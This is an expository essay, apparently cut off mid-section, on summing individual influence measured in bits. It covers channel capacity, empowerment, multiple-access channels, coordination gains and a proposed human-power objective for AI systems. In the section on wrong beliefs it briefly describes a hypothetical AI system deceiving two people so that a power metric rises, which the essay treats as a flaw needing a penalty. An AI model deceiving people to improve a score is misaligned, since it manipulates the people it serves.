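# Coordination costs and the gap between summed individual capacity and usable collective control

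## What is being added up: individual capacity, joint capacity and control

A coordination cost is the communication, attention, time and effort that a group spends to make its members' actions fit together. Examples include the time two people carrying a sofa downstairs spend agreeing who goes first, and the effort a country spends holding an election. These costs complicate measuring a group's influence by adding up the influence of its members. Information theory, the mathematics of signals, can express each person's influence in bits, which roughly measure how many different outcomes that person's choices can produce. Someone who wants an indicator of how much say humans have over their future has a reason to try adding these numbers up.

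The total can be far too high because people act in one shared world, where one person's action can block or cancel another's, and because a large joint effect usually needs an agreement that nobody has made yet. It can also be too low, because some groups can together do things that no member can do even part of alone. To tell when each error occurs, one has to know what the bits measure.

### Coins and switches

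Entropy measures uncertainty. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a person who always guesses heads will usually be right. A two-headed coin has none. When n outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n, so eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits.

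Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If someone tosses a fair coin and writes down the result, the coin and the note share 1 bit of information, while two coins tossed separately share none.

Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), applied this to noisy equipment. If a switch sends a 0 or a 1 a thousand times a second, each equally often, and noise flips one symbol in a hundred, the line carries 919 bits a second. That is less than the 990 left after subtracting the errors, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. This uncertainty removes 81 of the 1,000 bits sent each second. Shannon also considered noise so heavy that the received symbols are unrelated to the sent ones. About half still match by chance, but the line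 carries zero bits, since flipping a coin at the receiving end would work equally well.

How much gets through also depends on how the sender uses the switch. Someone who only ever sends 0 conveys nothing, even on a perfect line. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the sender's best case:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

The noisy switch transmits the most information when 0 and 1 are used equally often, so its capacity is 0.919 bits per use. Shannon proved that suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below the capacity C, but at no rate above it.

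### Empowerment

The step from telegraphs to influence is short. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treated an agent's actions as the message and the agent's own later sensations as the received signal. They defined empowerment as the capacity of that channel:

Empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S)

where Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent's sensors read afterwards. It is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses.

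If every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to counting. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) showed in their later *Empowerment* that an agent's empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can reach. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. In the open, a single move can leave it on any of five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, leaving three reachable squares and about 1.58 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) stresses that the measure concerns the link between intentional action and the final state, so chance variation, such as a gust of wind that scatters the agent across the maze, adds no bits.

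Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Klyubin and colleagues imagined an agent with "free will" that may pick any sequence of actions. A second paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), compares the calculation to removing whatever controls the agent and studying the "empty shell" that remains. So a citizen who has never voted has the same capacity as a neighbour who votes in every election. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "effective empowerment". This is the mutual information under everyone's actual behaviour, with no maximum taken, so the citizen who has never voted scores zero.

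Unlike mutual information, capacity also measures causal influence. A cock's crow and the sunrise share a lot of information, and I(X;Y) is the same whichever comes first. Computing capacity requires setting the action freely and observing what changes. Making the cock crow at midnight does not make the sun rise, so the cock's capacity over the sunrise is zero.

Every figure in bits depends on which outcomes are counted as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. The two actions have the same result for someone who looks only at the page, but different results for someone who also feels which hand moved. This choice is a technicality for one agent, but with several it can determine whether adding their capacities makes sense.

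### Two people and one outcome

Take two people, A and B, and an outcome R that both of them can see and that may depend on what each does. No figure for A alone exists until somebody says what B is doing. The simplest assumption holds B's action fixed at some value b, and A's at some value a when B's turn comes:

A's capacity = max over p(a) of I(A;R | B=b)

B's capacity = max over p(b) of I(B;R | A=a)

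Summed individual capacity is the total of the two people's individual capacities. Each person's capacity can also be calculated by assuming that the other acts at random with known odds, so that the other's actions count as noise. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. Each simulated agent treats the others' actions as noise and calculates which pattern of its own actions would get the most information through. The agents repeat this calculation in turn until none can gain by changing only its own pattern, a state called a Nash equilibrium.

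The choice of assumption matters. Yang and colleagues simulated a grid world with a user, a bystander, and an AI assistant that learned to raise the user's empowerment. They compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander had less empowerment in between 27 and 96 per cent of randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The bystander still had all the same moves, but they made less difference because of what someone else was doing.

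For the pair as a whole, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), define two quantities:

Independent capacity = max over p(a)p(b) of I(A,B;R)

Joint capacity = max over p(a,b) of I(A,B;R)

Under independent capacity, A and B may each mix their actions in any proportions, but their choices are not linked. Capdepuy and colleagues call this "total capacity", although it is not a total of anything. Under joint capacity, A and B may use any pattern of actions, as if one mind chose both. Capdepuy and colleagues point out that the same model covers a single agent with two separate actuators. Joint capacity is never smaller than independent capacity, because it also allows every unlinked pattern.

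Where the two differ, the extra capacity comes from linked choices, and something must link them. In the model of Capdepuy and colleagues, the link is a common signal, a message or event that both people observe and can base their actions on. The formula for joint capacity assumes that a rich enough signal exists and includes no term for coordination cost.

Now suppose a strongbox opens only if A and B turn their keys together, and let R be whether it opens. The individual figures, in bits, come out like this:

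| Assumption about the other person | A's capacity | B's capacity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the key | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Turns the key at random, half the time | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Leaves the key alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair has 1 bit, whichever row is used, because the box has only two states and the pair can produce either. Joint and independent capacity are equal here. If A always turns the key, B's choice alone determines whether the box opens, and neither needs a signal from the other at the time. The middle row is low because one cannot tell from a shut box whether A left the key alone or turned it when B did not.

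The sum is therefore double the true figure, about two thirds of it, or zero, all for the same box. The 2 in the top row counts one bit twice. A has a full bit only while B's key stays turned, which requires B to give up choosing, and B's bit requires the same of A. Both conditions can be assumed together in a calculation, but they cannot both hold while the two people are using the choices they have been credited with.

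Adding individual capacities is sometimes correct. If R is a panel that shows the position of each key, it has four states. Each person sets half of the panel regardless of what the other does, so the sum of 2 bits is correct. Adding goes wrong when part of the outcome depends on more than one person.

### Capacity and control

Suppose a hundred people vote on a motion by tossing coins. Their votes completely determine the result and carry a little over 0.99 bits of information about it. The figure is less than one bit because about 8 per cent of such votes end in a tie, which defeats the motion. By the measures so far, this electorate is using nearly all its capacity, even though nobody has steered the result.

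Political philosophers draw a version of this distinction. Pettit (2013), in *Democratic control*, argues that people control a state only if they influence it and that influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. He gives the example, retold by Ingham (2015) in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, of a busy road junction. Someone who stands in the middle waving their arms influences the traffic, while a police officer who does the same controls it by imposing a pattern on it.

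Control can also be measured in bits if we include a goal. Let G be the result the group has settled on before anyone acts. Capacity concerns how actions affect R, while control concerns how G affects R. If the coin-tossers are told that the motion must pass, or that it must fail, they will get it right half the time, averaged over the two goals. Shannon's coin at the far end of the dead line is right equally often, and in both cases zero bits pass from goal to result. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) uses a quantity of this kind to train artificial agents, a lower bound for the mutual information between a chosen skill or goal and the state the agent reaches.

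Information from goal to result is still not quite enough to show control, because a group that always got the opposite of what it wanted would score a full bit. Ingham constructs a milder case within Pettit's model of democracy. A government prefers policy z to x and x to y, and it must respect every norm that all citizens accept. At first a shared norm rules out z, so the government picks x, which one citizen finds unacceptable. She then drops that norm and comes to accept only x. Because the norm is no longer shared, the government can switch to z, which she still rejects, so her change of attitude affects policy in a way she opposes.

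Usable collective control therefore means how reliably a group can bring about whichever outcome it chooses, given the coordination it can manage. A committee that can only say yes does not control the answer, even when yes is the answer it wants. Joint capacity sets an upper limit on control. If the goal G can affect the result R only through what people do, the information from G to R cannot exceed the joint capacity, and the two keyholders can never steer among more than two outcomes. How far a real group falls below this limit depends on other factors, which the strongbox example is enough to show.

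One obstacle is that actions can interfere with one another. Capdepuy and colleagues describe the environment as a "choke point" through which everyone's influence has to pass. The box, for example, can hold only one bit, however many keyholders there are.

Dispersed information also limits what a group can control. Suppose A and B form what theorists call a team, a group whose members share one goal but hold different information. A knows on which day the box should open and B does not. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved that each bit a controller learns about a system can reduce uncertainty about the outcome by at most one bit more than is possible without that information. Anything A knows but cannot communicate to B cannot guide B's actions.

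Incentives and mutual expectations can also keep the box shut. B may know the day but stay at home because the walk is long and the contents will be shared. With many keyholders and a lock that needs only some of them, this becomes a collective action problem, in which all would gain if enough people acted but each has a reason to hold back. Even two willing people will leave the box shut if each expects the other not to come.

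## The view that collective power is built from individual power

One response to these obstacles is to count them as limits on individual power. If B probably won't turn up, A has little power over the box, and a good measure of A's power should be low for that reason. On this view, a population has no power beyond what its members can each achieve, given how the others are likely to behave. Measuring the population's power then requires measuring each member's power properly and combining the results sensibly.

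Heitzig and Potham (2026) work out this view in detail in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want AI systems to aim at keeping people powerful, which requires a numerical measure of people's power. They do not use channel capacity as that measure because it has no clear connection to anyone's ability to attain goals.

### From goals to bits

Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of states of the world, namely those in which the person would have what they wanted. Their first quantity, C, is the chance that person h would attain goal g if h pursued it, with later success counting for less:

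C(h,g) = 1 if g already holds; otherwise γ × the expected value of C(h,g) one step later

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and C is 0 if everything ends without g. The expected value depends on what everyone else does, which depends on what they want. The calculation assumes no knowledge of anyone's actual goals, so it averages the others' behaviour over all the goals they might have.

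Individual power, I, combines a person's chances across all their possible goals:

I(h) = log₂ Σ C(h,g)^ζ, summed over goals

Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, as with empowerment. The exponent ζ must be above 1, which gives reliable goals more weight, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. With ζ = 2, two goals that a person can attain with certainty give 1² + 1² = 2, or one bit. Four goals with a 50% chance each give 4 × ¼ = 1, or zero bits.

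Unlike channel capacity, I also accounts for human error. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option. With 19 options, they have about 2.4 bits of power. If the menu grows to 100 options, they pick wrongly so often that their power falls to 1.5 bits, even though their channel capacity rises from 4.2 bits to 6.6.

### Combining people without adding them up

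Aggregate power, P, is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(h)), summed over people

where ξ sets how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, a person who has no bits contributes 1 to the sum, a person with one bit contributes ½, and a person with ten bits contributes about a thousandth. The sum therefore measures how disempowered people are, and the minus sign turns it round so that higher is better.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of axioms. Their Individualism axiom requires P to depend only on the individual powers, so a fact about a group can affect P only by changing what some member can attain. Another axiom requires P to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. A third requires some losses to one person to be too great for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.

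Here is how P compares with a plain sum for three people, with ξ = 1:

| A's power | B's power | C's power | Plain sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 | −0.59 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | −0.58 |

In the first row, each person contributes ⅛, so the total is ⅜, and −log₂ ⅜ is 1.42. The plain sum is the same for the first three rows and far higher for the fourth, because one person there is very powerful. Heitzig and Potham reject it for these reasons. They worry mainly that people will lose power, so they want the most powerful to carry almost no weight. In their proof, the plain sum is one of three candidate formulas, and either of the two axioms about inequality and trade-offs eliminates it.

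P does not even add up across unrelated situations. Suppose A has a yes-or-no choice in one situation and B has one in another. P is −0.58 for each situation alone, because one of the two people has no say in it. When the two situations are combined, each person has one bit, and P is 0.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the work, Heitzig and Potham (2025) set ξ to 1 so that, under P, no gain to another person could make up for taking away someone's last yes-or-no choice. Smaller losses can be traded. Taking one option from a person who has many is acceptable if someone equally well off gains two, or if someone with twice as many gains five.

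The protection holds when one other person gains, but not when two do. If A, B and C start with one bit each, P is −0.58. Taking A's bit away and raising B and C to three bits each increases P to −0.32. According to the 2026 version, ruling out such a trade when k other people gain requires 2^ξ to be at least k + 1. This means ξ must be at least about 1.6 for two beneficiaries and about 33 for a world of eight billion people. At 33, P depends almost entirely on the least powerful people alive.

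P is also a poor measure of a population's total power. With ξ = 1, if the population doubles and everyone's power stays the same, P falls by one bit. It works better for comparing the same people in different situations.

### Reasons for counting person by person

Adding up individual power can hide some people's losses. Yang and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the manager's colleagues to organise their own work. In a plain sum, the manager's gain could mask their loss. Measuring each person's power separately at least reveals the loss, and P then weights it heavily if the colleagues had little power to begin with.

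Counting people's resources would not adequately measure their power. Heitzig and Potham borrow here from the capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* explains that people differ in how well they can turn the same goods into real opportunities. Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, notes that the approach therefore stresses the additional resources that some people, such as disabled people, need.

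Measuring power individually also avoids having to say what a group wants, which can depend on how its members' disagreements are settled. A person can have goals without any such procedure, so the calculation doesn't need to assume that a group has a mind of its own. The chapter *Individualism and the Capability Approach* objects that some capabilities come only from collective action and are out of reach for any single individual. A defender of the individual view can accept this, because if workers can win a pay rise by striking together, each worker has a good chance of attaining that goal, provided the others are likely to strike.

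Coordination enters the measure through that proviso. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version gives the example of a road where people usually drive on the right. Each driver keeps right because they expect the others to, which prevents collisions that would reduce people's power later. The norm raises everyone's individual power, and the formula needs no separate term for it.

C can also account for time spent coordinating, because it discounts delay. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, every member loses about 0.03 bits for each step the group spends talking before it acts. A model of behaviour can also include people's mistakes and their wrong beliefs about one another.

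Wrong beliefs, however, can raise P. In another example from the 2025 version, two people with one goal each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability ¾. If only one does, that person's chance is ⅓ and the other's is 1. If neither does, both have a chance of ⅙. Each person therefore does best by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. With correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other refuses, and P is −3.32. If an AI system deceives both into expecting a refusal, both cooperate and P rises to −1.83. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour. Without such a penalty, P cannot distinguish people who have coordinated from people someone has steered.

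The experiments so far provide little evidence about groups. In the 2025 version, a simulated robot that learned to increase a human's power fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way in all five training runs. But the simulation included only one human, so it did not test the formula for combining individuals' power.

### The two keys again

Suppose A and B each have two possible goals, the box open or the box shut, and each turns their key exactly when they want it open. Averaged over B's two goals, B turns the key half the time. A can be sure of keeping the box shut but has only an even chance of opening it. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, A's power is log₂(1² + ½²), or 0.32 bits. B's is the same, and P is −0.68. (A's channel capacity against a partner who turned the key at random was also 0.32 bits, but that is a coincidence of these numbers.)

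This captures the fact that each person has a veto and neither can open the box alone. It also prevents the double count in which both people had a full bit, because each person's behaviour must be the same in both calculations. If B always turns the key, A gets a full bit, but the box is then open half the time whatever B wants. B's power is therefore log₂(¼ + ¼), or −1 bit, and P falls to −1.32.

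The measure doesn't account for agreement. Suppose A and B always want the same thing. Acting just as before, they now get the box open whenever they want it open and shut whenever they want it shut, so together they control it completely. Each still has only 0.32 bits of power, because the calculation for A averages over B's possible goals as if they were independent of A's. With ten keyholders the error is much larger. By the same calculation, each has a 1 in 512 chance of opening the box when they want to and less than six millionths of a bit of power, even though ten people who agree can open it whenever they want.

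One could add to the model a phone call after which B does what A asks. The individual powers would then reflect the arrangement, but the modeler has to know that the call will happen and that B will comply. The formula assumes these facts and does not measure how hard it would be to make them true. Heitzig and Potham also mention in a footnote that one could define power for groups with collective goals, which would mean giving up Individualism.

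### Capacity as a ceiling

Even for one person, capacity and the ability to attain goals can come apart. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved how the two are related for one person interacting with one AI system:

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the events that follow. It measures how much an observer who sees only those events can learn about the goal, and it is the one-person version of the information from goal to result discussed earlier. Empowerment is an upper limit on goal revelation, just as joint capacity is for a group, because empowerment is a maximum over possible patterns of behavior, including the person's actual one.

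The floor, B, comes from individual power. Imagine that the observer guesses the person's goal by looking at which goal came about. If the person usually succeeds, the guess is usually right, and a standard result called Fano's inequality turns a low error rate into a minimum amount of information. With N equally likely goals, no two of which can be attained together, the guess is wrong at most a fraction e = 1 − 2^I/N of the time. The floor is then

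B = log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If e is above (N − 1)/N, which is no better than random guessing, B is zero. For A and the strongbox, treating B's key as a matter of chance, the three figures are 0.05, 0.31 and 0.32 bits.

Neither inequality holds in reverse. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person has four goals and three steps in which to act. Under one policy of the AI system, a board of seven switches responds to the person, but every route to a goal is blocked. The person can flip one switch or wait at each step, so there are 8³ possible histories and empowerment is 9 bits. Goal revelation is zero. Under another policy, the switches don't respond, but the person can reach any goal immediately. Empowerment is then only 3.7 bits, so a system that maximised it would choose the first policy.

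Goal revelation can also be high while every goal fails, as with the group that always got the opposite of what it wanted. Suppose a person has two goals and an interface that delivers the chosen one nine times in ten and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits and the floor is 0.53. If the interface is rewired so that asking for either goal delivers the other, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they wanted, and the floor drops to zero. This failure depends on the person not knowing how the interface works, because if they discovered the swap they could ask for the opposite. A person shut out of their goals by the switchboard, however, could do nothing about it.

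Adding people's capacities therefore means adding upper limits. A thousand people, each with a separate switchboard, would have a combined capacity of 9,000 bits but could not attain any of their goals. None of them gets in another's way, so coordination does not explain the error.

The measures agree better in less contrived conditions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, of which 0.497 appeared as goal revelation; the guaranteed minimum was 0.274. Yet the same state scored highest on both measures in only 58 per cent of environments, even though every outcome was a possible goal and no wiring was swapped. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove their result for one person and leave open the case of several people whose separate goals must all show in one shared course of events.

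## The view that a shared world is one channel with many senders

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave open the case in which several people's choices must all be reflected in one course of events. Telecommunications engineers have long studied this kind of problem. Many mobile phones can transmit to one mast at the same time, and the mast receives a single combined signal. The standard model is the multiple-access channel. For two senders, it specifies the actions open to each and the probability p(r|a,b) of each result r when they take actions a and b. When the model is applied to people, the shared world is the receiver. A population's capacity is then a property of the channel its members share, and their individual capacities do not determine it.

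Kosut, Effros and Langberg (2021), in *Every Bit Counts*, point out that other senders can be seen as a nuisance or a help. To any one sender, the others are interference that can only slow its message, but the receiver often gets the most information in total when everyone transmits at once. Capdepuy and colleagues applied a simplified version of the model to pairs of agents, in which both act once, at the same moment, from a known starting point, and both see the whole result.

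### A ceiling for people who act separately

A multiple-access channel has a capacity region, which is the set of rates that A and B can achieve together:

A's rate ≤ I(A;R|B)

B's rate ≤ I(B;R|A)

A's rate + B's rate ≤ I(A,B;R)

In the strongbox, either keyholder can have a rate of 1 bit, but the third line limits their combined rate to 1 bit.

Summed individual capacity leaves out the third line. It is still an upper limit on what A and B can do if nothing links their choices, provided that each person's capacity assumes the other's most favourable fixed action. The proof takes two lines:

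I(A,B;R) = I(A;R) + I(B;R|A) ≤ I(A;R|B) + I(B;R|A)

I(A;R|B) + I(B;R|A) ≤ A's capacity + B's capacity

The first line splits the information into A's part and B's part, then uses the fact that when the choices are independent, knowing what B did never makes A's action harder to infer from the result. The second line holds because I(A;R|B) is an average over B's actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. The same argument works for any number of people.

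The first line doesn't hold when choices are linked. If B always copies A, anyone who knows B's action already knows A's, so I(A;R|B) is zero no matter how much the result reveals about A. The ceiling therefore doesn't apply to people who coordinate.

### Small channels

Three channels from Capdepuy and colleagues show what can happen. In each, A and B have two options.

In the erasure channel, each person presses a button or doesn't, and the result is the number of presses. In the XOR channel, the result shows only whether the two chose differently, as with a stairwell light that has a switch on each floor. The totalistic channel works like a committee of two that tosses a coin when its members disagree: if they choose the same option, that option is the result, and otherwise the result is random. Here are the capacities in bits, with the sum calculated at the most favourable fixed actions:

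| Channel | Sum | Independent capacity | Joint capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2 | 1.5 | 1.585 |
| XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Totalistic | 0.644 | 0.5 | 1 |

The sum is too high for the first two channels. With the buttons, a count of one doesn't show who pressed, so four combinations of actions produce only three results. Only linked choices can make all three equally likely, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. With the light, the sum counts one bit twice, as it did with the strongbox.

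For the committee, the sum of the members' separate capacities is lower than their joint capacity. If B always votes yes, A can guarantee a yes by voting yes, but voting no only makes the result a coin toss. That gives A a capacity of 0.322 bits. B has the same capacity, so the sum is 0.644 bits. Together they can guarantee either result, so their joint capacity is one bit.

Capdepuy and colleagues sort channels into three classes. In a non-interfering channel, such as the panel that shows both keys, the senders control separate parts of the result and coordination adds nothing. In a strongly interfering channel, such as the erasure or totalistic channel, the joint capacity is higher than the independent capacity. In a weakly interfering channel, such as the XOR channel, the two capacities are equal, but a common signal can still help the senders share the available capacity.

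In the stairwell light example, suppose that A and B want equal rates, and that someone reading one person's message from the light doesn't know what the other did. Without a link between A and B, each person's switching obscures the other's, and they get at most about 0.21 bits each. If a signal tells them whose turn it is, each controls the light alone half the time and gets half a bit.

Small physical details can change a channel's class. Capdepuy and colleagues put two simulated agents on a line of tiles, where each could step left, step right or stay put. They could not share a tile, and if both stepped towards the same empty one, chance decided which of them got it. Each agent can reach three positions if the other keeps out of the way, so the sum is the same at every distance:

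| Starting position | Sum | Independent capacity | Joint capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 3.17 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One empty tile between them | 3.17 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two empty tiles between them | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

The sum of individual capacities is correct only when the agents are too far apart to collide. With one tile between them, eight of the nine pairs of moves each lead to a certain and distinct result. The ninth sends both agents to the middle tile. Linked agents can avoid that pair and choose among the other eight, which gives exactly 3 bits.

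Capdepuy and colleagues then removed the option of staying put. All three capacities became 2 bits at every distance, even though the agents could still collide. Collisions reduce capacity only when they make different choices lead to the same result. With only two moves per agent, the four possible pairs of moves led to four distinguishable results, one of which was a collision.

### What a common signal adds

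The committee's extra half bit comes with a qualification. Capdepuy and colleagues proved that a common signal C adds no "original" information, meaning information that is not already in the signal:

max I(A,B;R|C) = independent capacity

This is because C accounts for every link between A's choice and B's. Once C is known, their choices are independent, so A and B can send no more information than people who choose independently.

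Suppose both committee members copy a coin that they can see. They never disagree, and the result carries a full bit, but anyone who has seen the coin already knows the result. Whether that bit counts as control depends on where the signal comes from. Joint capacity is the same whether the members copy a coin, somebody else's instruction or a decision the two of them have reached, but they have a say in the result only in the last case, where they control it perfectly.

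Capdepuy and colleagues tested how much capacity a channel gains when its senders link their choices. They sampled channels with two senders, two options each and four possible results, from a grid of about 1.5 million. Joint capacity, with linked choices, was never more than twice independent capacity. They also searched channels of other sizes and found no exception.

However, the doubling limit does not hold in general. If committee members have three options each, and the result is random among the three whenever they disagree, joint capacity is 1.585 bits, while independent capacity is about 0.69, less than half. With 1,024 options, members who always match have 10 bits. Members without a link do best by using only two of the options, which gives them only about 1.5 bits.

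Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues (2022), in *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels*, proved that the gap can be arbitrarily large. They built channels from games in which two players each receive a question and give an answer. If the answers fit together, the players win and the receiver sees both questions. Otherwise, it sees random ones. Players who can communicate always win, so the receiver always sees the real questions, but if players nearly always lose without communicating, it gets almost no information.

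Seshadri and colleagues also note that it is easier to calculate what a perfectly coordinated population could do than what an uncoordinated one could. A standard algorithm finds joint capacity, but calculating independent capacity to high precision is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

### Large populations

Two larger cases show how the errors change with the number of people. Both are worked out here from the definitions, not taken from a published study.

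In a majority vote among 101 people on a yes-or-no motion, each voter's capacity depends on how the other 100 are assumed to vote. If they are assumed to split evenly, every voter decides the outcome and has a capacity of 1 bit, for a sum of 101 bits. If they are assumed to toss coins, a voter decides the outcome only when the coins split 50–50, which has a probability of about 0.08. Overall, switching from no to yes raises the motion's chance of passing from 46 to 54 per cent. Each voter's capacity is therefore about 0.0046 bits, and the sum is about 0.46 bits.

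The outcome carries 1 bit in both cases, and independent and joint capacity are both 1 bit. When every voter faces a tie, the sum rises by 1 bit with each new voter. With coin-tossers, however, each voter's share shrinks almost exactly as fast as the number of voters grows, so the sum stays near 0.46 bits even with millions of voters.

The sum also depends on people's opinions. If each of the other voters has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, the sum for 101 people drops to about 0.09 bits. The ballots and rules are the same as before, and the voters could still produce either outcome. An indicator built on this sum would show that the public had lost most of its influence when people had merely come to agree.

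The second case has many weak senders. Imagine 100 people pushing a heavy raft that waves are also pushing about at random. On a Gaussian channel, the result is the total of everyone's pushes plus bell-shaped noise. A sender's signal-to-noise ratio s compares the average power of their signal with that of the noise. For k equal senders, the three quantities are

Sum = k × ½ log₂(1 + s)

Independent capacity = ½ log₂(1 + ks)

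Joint capacity = ½ log₂(1 + k²s)

Unlinked pushes partly cancel, so their power grows in proportion to k. Aligned pushes add up in full: a hundred people pushing the same way at the same moment push 100 times as hard as one person, and power is the square of that. With s = 0.01, the figures in bits are:

| Number of senders | Sum | Independent capacity | Joint capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
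| 100 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 1.73 | 6.64 |
| 10,000 | 71.8 | 3.33 | 9.97 |

With 100 senders, the sum of individual capacities overstates what they can do separately by nearly half, but is less than a quarter of what they can do together. The sum equals their joint capacity at roughly 900 senders. With 10,000, it is seven times what they could achieve even with perfect coordination.

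Summed individual capacity can be too high or too low for the same people on the same raft, depending only on how many of them there are, so no fixed discount for coordination could correct it. Joint capacity also rests on a demanding assumption here, that all the senders follow one pattern, which limits them to plans that everybody carries out together.

### The first bits of cooperation

Joint capacity assumes a perfect link between the senders, but even a weak link can help a good deal. In the erasure channel, A and B reach joint capacity when both press a third of the time, both hold back a third of the time, and only one presses the rest of the time. Their choices then share only 0.082 bits of information, yet capacity rises by 0.085 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues had expected the gain never to exceed the amount of coordination, and they could not explain why it did.

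Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2016), in *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC*, proved a much stronger result. They add a cooperation facilitator, which receives information from each sender about its message and returns a limited number of bits to each sender before they transmit. For a large class of channels, including the erasure channel, the gain in the senders' total rate divided by the number of bits the facilitator returns grows without limit as that number approaches zero.

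For two senders on a Gaussian channel, the benefit of coordination is at least a constant times the square root of the number of bits they share, when that number is small. This is because signals with a small correlation ρ share about 0.72ρ² bits, while the extra power from partial alignment is proportional to ρ. Halving the correlation therefore cuts the shared bits to a quarter but only halves the extra power.

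Suppose each sender has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. If the facilitator sends each of them a hundredth of a bit per use of the channel, their total rate can rise by about 0.11 bits, between five and six times what the facilitator sent. At a ten-thousandth of a bit each, the rise is about 0.012 bits, or 60 times what was sent. But perfect alignment only raises capacity from 3.83 bits to 4.32, so cooperation can add at most half a bit.

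The theorem also requires several conditions. One is that some linked pattern of the senders' choices, using only actions that the best unlinked pattern also uses, must carry more information than it does. The exact condition is slightly weaker. The stairwell light, the strongbox and the majority vote gain nothing from a facilitator because their joint and independent capacities are equal.

The facilitator must also know something about what each sender intends, and the theorem doesn't count the bits the senders use to tell it. *Negligible Cooperation* (Noorzad, Langberg and Effros, 2019) notes that the gain for two senders can never exceed the number of bits they send to the facilitator. If bits in both directions are counted, the gain is therefore at most one bit for each bit exchanged with the facilitator. The theorem describes a short final instruction, sent after the facilitator has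 heard from the senders. For a public, most of the coordination cost may lie in finding out what people intend.

The go-between also has to combine what it hears. If it only passes messages along, the gain is at most the number of bits it passes. The same limit applies when two senders talk directly, according to *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014), which gave the first example of a go-between doing far better. In that example, each sender has 2^m possible signals, and a fixed table marks every pair of signals as good, meaning it arrives intact, or bad, meaning it is lost. Nearly all pairs in any large block of the table are bad, so senders who choose separately lose most of what they send. But every short run of signals contains at least one that forms a good pair with the other sender's choice. The go-between only has to identify that signal, which takes slightly more than log₂ m bits.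 For large m, the gain is at least about 0.76m bits, minus the few that the go-between sends.

An ordinary participant can act as the facilitator. Noorzad and colleagues describe three senders in which the first two can talk only to the third, who has no message of its own. One round of communication doesn't help, because the third sender has to speak before it has heard anything. With a second round, it can facilitate, and on suitable channels the gain per bit from the first bits exchanged is again unbounded.

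All these figures are rates over many uses of a channel. Kosut and colleagues studied the extreme case in which the facilitator sees both messages and sends a single bit for the entire transmission. That bit lets the senders deliver on the order of √n extra bits over n uses, so the gain per use shrinks towards zero as n grows. Noorzad and colleagues proved that this must happen whenever the number of facilitator bits grows more slowly than n, if the error rate has to be low only on average over all messages. If even the worst-case message must get through reliably, a fixed number of bits can produce a gain per use that does not shrink to zero on some channels. Both results depend on codes that spread a message over many uses, so a public that faces a decision once cannot rely on either.

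### Other people as noise

Shah and colleagues use a different channel, which engineers call an interference channel. Each agent cares only about its own future state, so it has its own receiver instead of sharing one, and it treats the other agents' actions as noise.

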